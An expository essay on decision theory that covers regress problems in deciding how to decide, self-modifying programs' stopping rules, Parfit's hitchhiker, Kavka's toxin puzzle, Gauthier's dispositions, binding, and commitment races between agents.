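Working out whether further thought is worthwhile itself takes thought, so a rule to stop thinking when more thought isn't worth the effort may not end the regress of cost. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when more thought isn't worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether there is really a regress problem here.

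Mongin uses a simplified version of a model he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988 to show how the problem can arise. A firm chooses how much to produce, and its best output depends on the wage it pays. It employs programmers to calculate that output, and they earn the same wage. At the first level, the firm looks for the rule that gives the most profitable output for each wage, ignoring the cost of the calculation. At the second, it looks for the best rule after subtracting the cost of running it. Finding that rule also has a cost, which the firm counts only at the third level.

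Suppose the best output is 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. The best rule at the first level is "produce 100 if wages are low and 60 if they are high". Mongin assumes that a rule with more possible answers costs more to run. The rule "always produce 100" would therefore be cheaper when wages are low, and "always produce 60" when they are high. The best policy at the second level is to pick whichever of these rules suits the wage. But this policy also has two possible answers, so the third level replaces it in the same way. Mongin proves that under his assumption the series never settles unless the best output is the same for every wage.

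Mongin concludes that optimizing is sometimes irrational, though he presents this as an argument, not a proof. In the example with two wages, the firm's output is the same whichever level it stops at. When wages are low, it always produces 100 units. Only the best method of reaching that answer keeps changing, so the example gives the firm more reason to stop early than to doubt its decision. Mongin also notes that the result depends on the wage affecting costs at every level.

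A less ambitious routine does settle. The firm can optimize up to a chosen level and then always accept the result from the level below. Mongin admits that this may be very inefficient. It also leaves open which level to choose, but a low one is more practical because, as Thorstad observes, the effort of solving these problems rises rapidly with each level, while the benefits soon diminish.

### Lipman's model

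Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether economists can consistently describe an agent as bad at choosing actions but perfect at choosing how to decide. He begins with Savage's remark that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

In one of Lipman's examples, an agent can take $100 or a payment that is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know whether the number is prime. Lipman treats this ignorance like ordinary uncertainty. Suppose the agent is 70% confident that the number isn't prime. The second payment is then worth $140 on average. If the agent tests the number first, it can expect (0.7 × $200) + (0.3 × $100) = $170, so the test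 is worth up to $30.

The agent now has a third option, to test the number before choosing. But it may not know how long the test will take or whether its calculator can handle it. It could investigate that too, perhaps by buying a book on algorithms, but then it would be uncertain about the book. Each new option adds uncertainty, which the agent then has further options for reducing.

Lipman's main result is that this expansion eventually stops at a set of options that already includes every way the agent could investigate its uncertainty about those same options. The agent then chooses whichever option seems best to it. No further decision about how to decide remains, because every available form of thinking more about how to decide is already in the set. We can therefore consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the best way to decide, as long as "best" means best in its own possibly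 mistaken opinion.

Going through all the finite levels (1, 2, 3 and so on) is usually not enough, because a procedure might investigate a question from level 1, then one from level 2, and continue upward. Such a procedure doesn't belong to any finite level, so Lipman continues the series past them. He assumes a limit, which can be infinite, on how many kinds of uncertainty one computation can address. There is also a limit on how many courses a procedure can take. If the series is long enough, no procedure can draw on levels all the way up, so every procedure has already appeared at some earlier level and further levels add no new ones.

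The result is weaker than it may sound because the levels are part of the economist's model, and the agent doesn't work through them. Lipman also proves that a suitable set of options exists but not how to find it, and he takes the agent's opinions about the options as given. He notes that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure. Thorstad objects that people with limited minds face nothing like an infinite series of problems. This objection is strong if the model is meant to guide people, but weaker if it is only meant to show that a description of them is consistent.

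### What a self-modifying program could run

A program doesn't need a justification before it acts, because it just executes its next instruction. A regress can stop it from acting only if its code makes it keep judging each theory by another. The practical question is which stopping points its designer can specify in the code.

Weatherson's answer doesn't include a procedure that the program could run. An observer who knew the correct theory could use it to judge the program's choices, but a designer would first have to decide which theory to install. Lipman's result is also suited to observers, since it doesn't include a method for constructing the set of options. The enkratic principle provides only part of a procedure. A designer can make a program act on its overall judgment about the theories, but still has to specify how the program forms that judgment.

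A program can apply Pettigrew's test by comparing its own rule with a list of candidates on the problems it expects to face. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving in general that its proofs are sound, but this comparison doesn't require such a proof.

The program can also combine convergence with a limit on costs. In the coin toss example, suppose the alternative is a sure payment of 3.2 and each new level costs 0.2 to calculate. After level 2, the toss is worth between 2.75 and 3.5, so taking the payment could lose up to 0.3, and one more level might be worthwhile. After level 3, the toss is worth at most about 3.31, so taking the payment could lose only about 0.11. That is less than the cost of another level, so the program takes the payment.

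This rule relies on assumptions that the program doesn't examine, including its confidence in each theory and the resources each level uses. A program that can rewrite itself could revise them later, but it would have to use its current stopping rule to decide how long to think about the change. If that rule stops too early, the program may never discover the fault, and if it never stops, the program will never finish considering a replacement.

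## Keeping to the new theory when its demands look costly

A permanent rewrite would ensure that the hitchhiker pays, but it wouldn't show that paying is rational. Suppose a causal agent expected to need a ride, switched to a policy-selecting theory, and has now reached the city. Its new theory requires it to pay the driver $1,000, which is a pure loss by its old standard because the driver has already rescued it.

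In Parfit's original story, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the traveler can't lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, so the driver needs no lie detector. The traveler is also "never self-denying": he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He promises a reward but knows he won't pay it once he is home. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert overnight.

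Parfit argues that the traveler cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The traveler could make the decision only if he were no longer someone who is never self-denying. An agent that wants the ride therefore has to change how it will actually choose in the city.

Paying the driver at least keeps a promise to someone who helped. Kavka's toxin puzzle removes that reason for following through. In his original version, an eccentric billionaire offers you $1 million for intending to drink a toxin the next day. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day and benefit nobody. According to *Just Imagine* (2023), the puzzle grew out of an earlier one about deterrence, and Kavka concluded from it that people can't intend whatever they want to intend.

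Kavka assumed a perfect detector, but Wapner (2024) considers detectors that make mistakes and puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70% to 80%. The puzzle remains even with an imperfect detector. Suppose the prize is $10,000, as in the earlier version, the sickness is as bad as losing $1,000, and the detector is right 75% of the time. Someone who sincerely intends to drink, and does, can expect $7,500 − $1,000 = $6,500. Someone who only pretends can expect $2,500. With these stakes, sincerity has the higher expected value whenever the detector is more than 55% accurate.

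### Whether a good disposition makes its acts rational

The philosopher David Gauthier argued for decades that people can have sufficient reason to carry out such plans. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts an example from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later. Both do better if they harvest together, but the farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the neighbor's help. The neighbor is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him of help in return.

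Gauthier evaluates whole courses of action. The farmer would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. He might end up doing that, but he can't plan to, because then his assurance wouldn't be sincere. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and honor it. Gauthier concludes that the farmer therefore has sufficient reason to help when the time comes. Gauthier thinks it would be troubling if people who successfully acted on their reasons had to expect to do worse by their own aims.

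Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attributes to Gauthier the more general view that an act is rational if it results from a disposition in the agent's interests. On this view, the agent in the city is right to pay. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects the same inference in the toxin case, arguing that a rational intention to drink doesn't make drinking rational.

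Parfit's main counterexample builds on one from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he obeys, to avoid leaving witnesses. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but while its effects last, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks this is plainly irrational, even though it results from a disposition the man had excellent reason to acquire. He calls such cases "rational irrationality".

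Gauthier answered that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now have no good effects, but Gauthier's view still implies that they are rational.

In a second example, two people who can't deceive each other share a desert island. One has a bomb and becomes disposed to carry out all his threats, hoping to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. In a careless moment, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the other man to refuse and die, but later revised his principle. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the principle, which also differ in what they imply about the hitchhiker.

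| Acting on a disposition is rational if the agent has reason to believe that | Supports refusing the coconut? | Supports paying the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| acquiring it would be beneficial (judged at the time) | Yes | Yes |
| acquiring it was beneficial overall (judged now) | Only if it brought greater benefits earlier | Yes |
| having it now is beneficial | No | No |

The third version works well in the coconut case but lets the hitchhiker break the promise. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, the disposition to pay has already secured the ride, and the hitchhiker would be better off losing it just long enough to leave without paying. Under the second version the hitchhiker keeps the promise, but Parfit finds a problem with this version too. If ignoring threats once saved the islander's life, he must refuse the coconut even when a rescue party has just landed and he could soon be free.

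Policy-selecting theories are closest to Gauthier's first version, which he abandoned. They recommend taking MacAskill's box with the bomb in it because doing so was a good policy beforehand, even though the agent can see that the policy has failed. On Gauthier's more moderate later view, as the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh summarizes it, acting on an intention is never rational if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed the intention. The hitchhiker's payment passes this test, because losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert, but carrying out a threat that has failed to deter an attack generally doesn't.

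The moderate view is more plausible, but it makes dispositions less useful. Suppose an agent intends to refuse blackmail but pays once someone blackmails it, because refusing would then do too much harm. A perfect predictor will foresee this and send the demand.

Lewis accepted that intending to retaliate against an attack could be rational, but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that anyone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy's benefits come from the disposition, and that the acts are only unwelcome side effects. This is convincing in the robbery, where the drug works whether or not the man burns anything, but less so if a perfect predictor responds to the act itself, since no one can then get the ride without later paying. A causal theorist will still say that paying does nothing to bring about the ride, since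 the agent is already in the city.

### Whether recommending a replacement refutes a theory

If CDT recommends its own replacement, that does not show that the replacement is correct. Parfit reports that the philosopher Shelly Kagan objected to an inference of this form. Applied to CDT, his objection is that if CDT is correct, a successor that leaves $1,000 in Newcomb's open box acts irrationally, and if CDT is incorrect, its recommendation has no authority.

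It also doesn't show that the successor is the best available. A causal agent compares possible successors by its own standard, so it picks Son of CDT, which still gives in to retro blackmail. An evidential agent would write a different successor, and since the two disagree about some problems, they can't both be right.

Critics of CDT can make a narrower argument that doesn't rely on CDT's authority. Causal, evidential and policy-selecting theorists all agree that, before meeting the driver, the hitchhiker would be better off as an agent that pays. Their agreement is strong evidence that the disposition to pay is useful, but they dispute whether paying is rational.

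Parfit argues that a theory may be true even if it is "self-effacing", meaning that it tells everyone to believe some other theory. He says it would be natural to hope that the best theory of rationality recommends believing itself, but that nothing guarantees the truth is so simple. Pettigrew, by contrast, originally argued that self-undermining theories are incorrect, for a reason similar to the thought that a correct theory could not recommend its own replacement.

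Parfit gives an example of how someone could live with this. Kate is a writer who thinks that only her own happiness is good for her. She would be bored if she cared less about her books, but because she cares so much, she sometimes works until she collapses and becomes depressed. By her own theory, working that hard is irrational, but changing her motives would be irrational too, because she would be less happy overall. She can therefore regard her occasional irrational acts as worth accepting.

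Causal theorists can say the same about one-boxing. They can hold that CDT is the correct criterion of rational action but a poor procedure for an agent that predictors will examine. The agent should then install a better procedure, and the resulting one-boxing is irrational but worth it. This position is consistent, but it also has a drawback. Any theory that forbids acts certain to make the agent worse off will require the hitchhiker to keep its money after the rescue. Before the rescue, a hitchhiker who follows such a theory will wish it followed a different one. A theory must therefore either require some acts that are certain to make the agent worse off or sometimes recommend its own replacement, and causal theorists accept the second option.

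Keeping the new procedure in place is the harder problem. If the agent still uses CDT to judge rewrites, once it reaches the city it will approve one that lets it leave without paying. The driver could foresee this and refuse the ride. The agent therefore has to either give up the power to change back or use its new theory to judge rewrites as well as ordinary acts. If it does the latter, outside observers may be the only ones who still judge it by the original criterion.

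People also find it hard to keep a belief when they remember adopting it only because it was useful. Parfit supposes that they might need hypnotists to change their beliefs about rationality and make them forget the reason for the change. A program can avoid this problem by overwriting the code that selects its actions, even if it keeps a record of why it did so.

### Blaming the inability to bind oneself

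Another defense of CDT and EDT is that their worst results arise because agents cannot bind themselves to a plan. In the case of Satan's apple, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's loss of Eden on this inability, not on standard decision theory. Meacham turns this into the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

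The principle would excuse some strange behavior. In a case Meacham discusses, a man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each. He knows that Death has already predicted which city he will go to and is waiting there. He is hungry and thirsty, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours from now. As a causal agent, he walks toward one city until he becomes more confident that Death is there, then turns around. He wastes four hours this way before he has to head for the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city at once and keep walking.

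Adopting the principle would also strengthen the "why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT. An evidential agent that can bind itself in advance will take one transparent box and bet on the Yankees, so its losses in those examples no longer count against EDT. A causal agent still loses in Newcomb's problem if the predictor acted before the agent was born.

Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it to an older defense of CDT, which points out that the man who fears Death could toss a coin to choose between the cities. If Death can't predict the coin, the man has a 50% chance of surviving. But this changes the problem, because in the original he has no such coin and almost no chance of surviving. Giving Eve the power to bind herself changes her problem in the same way. Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result is no objection to a decision rule if every rule would produce it without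 binding. That principle doesn't help CDT or EDT, because his cohesive decision theory avoids the disasters without binding.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz offers causal theorists a better reply. The reply is that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like someone else's. Two players who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma do badly as a pair, but this doesn't show that either made a mistake. Similarly, a series of choices can turn out badly although each was the best available at the time. The reply is consistent, but an agent that doesn't think of its later self as a separate player has little reason to accept it.

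The power to bind oneself can even be harmful, as Schwarz shows in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. In his example, a closed box contains $100 only if a predictor foresaw one-boxing, and the open box is empty. The agent can take one box, take both or let a coin decide. The predictor foresees this choice infallibly, but not how a coin will land. The agent must then bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet against it wins $75 or loses $25.

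An agent that makes the two choices separately can take one box and then bet on accuracy, for a total of $125. Given that it will bet on accuracy, taking both boxes would leave it with only $25. If it could commit to both choices at once, however, CDT would rule out this plan, because with the $100 already in the box, taking both boxes and betting against accuracy would bring $175. The only plan the agent could then settle on is to toss the coin and bet against accuracy, worth $75 on average. Schwarz relies on a version of CDT that picks the best of several stable choices, and he admits that such cases are unusual.

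### Switching too late or too early

An agent that delays a switch loses any benefits that depend on predictions made in the meantime. Switching earlier secures more of these benefits, but the agent then has to choose its policy when it knows less. This tradeoff matters most when other agents are also making commitments.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who reason about consequences may rush to commit before others do, sometimes with disastrous results. He was particularly concerned about advanced AI systems that can modify themselves. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other, shows the problem. The payoffs below are illustrative.

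| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 2 | 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 3 | −10 |

If the agent visibly commits to going straight, a driver who hasn't committed yet will swerve, and the agent gets 3. But with probability c, the other driver has already committed without the agent knowing, and they crash, which gives the agent −10. Committing is therefore worth 3(1 − c) − 10c. If the agent doesn't commit, it swerves and gets 2 if the other driver also swerves, or 1 if the other has committed, so not committing is worth 2(1 − c) + c. Committing is better whenever c is less than 1/12. If both drivers estimate c at 5%, each will prefer to commit, and they will crash if they do so at the same moment.

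Learning more before committing can be a disadvantage. A driver who learns that the other has committed to going straight will swerve, so each may prefer to commit before looking. The earlier game in which a human writes 9 and an updateless agent writes 1 has the same structure, because the agent does worse by working out the human's choice before making its own. Adopting a policy-selecting theory doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still has to decide how much to think before it fixes its policy.

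An agent that fixes its policy early may also overlook an important possibility. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed "open-minded updatelessness" in 2023 to deal with this. Their agent keeps its policy when it learns which of the possibilities it had considered is actual, but if it becomes aware of one it had never considered, it revises its prior to include that possibility and works out the best policy again.

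For example, suppose the hitchhiker's original policy was to pay. Once in the city, it realizes that drivers might sabotage cars to sell rescues. By the earlier figures, the expected loss from each breakdown is $10,990 for an agent that pays and $990,000 for one that doesn't. Paying is therefore still the better policy unless it makes breakdowns more than about 90 times as likely. If it does so under the agent's revised prior, the agent stops paying. An ordinary updateless agent would keep paying because its original prior overlooked sabotage.

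This flexibility makes the agent less predictable. An honest driver has to consider what the hitchhiker might think of on the way to the city, and an opponent could bring up a new possibility just to get the agent to drop a commitment. The agent also has to judge what probability it would have given to something it had never thought of, without letting what it has since observed affect the answer. If it thinks of sabotage only because it sees a cut fuel line, it may find it hard to set that evidence aside. The proposal also doesn't end commitment races, because an opponent can still commit first.

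### Loyalty to a past self

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Elias Schmied suggests that the dispute would be easier to resolve if people stopped treating policy-selecting theories as accounts of rational choice that compete with CDT. Schmied proposes that people make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Keeping it is a way of cooperating with one's past self. Once in the city, the hitchhiker can think that paying is irrational and still pay, out of a kind of loyalty. This is close to a general policy of what Parfit called rational irrationality.

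The proposal lets a causal theorist behave much like a functional one without changing their view of rationality. Schmied thinks people lose little by starting late, because few predictions of their earlier selves were accurate enough to matter. Keeping the commitment can still harm the agent. Schmied applies it to a version of MacAskill's bomb problem in which the safe option means hours of cleaning up glitter. The agent begs, weeps and reaches for the safe box, but then takes the one with the bomb. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether a real person could be that loyal.

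Schmied calls the general commitment "tautologically" good, but this is true only once someone has specified what would have been good to commit to, judged from what time and on what information. One reader asked whether he had just committed to always demanding $9 in a $10 ultimatum game. If everyone made that commitment, nobody would reach an agreement.

Another reader objected that it is too early to accept that people should make their future selves irrational, because a better account of rationality might let them do what is rational. Schmied partly agrees. He presents the idea mainly as a way to help the two sides talk, and thinks it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the underlying questions about what is real. An agent who sees the bomb still has to decide whether the possibilities in which the box was empty should count.
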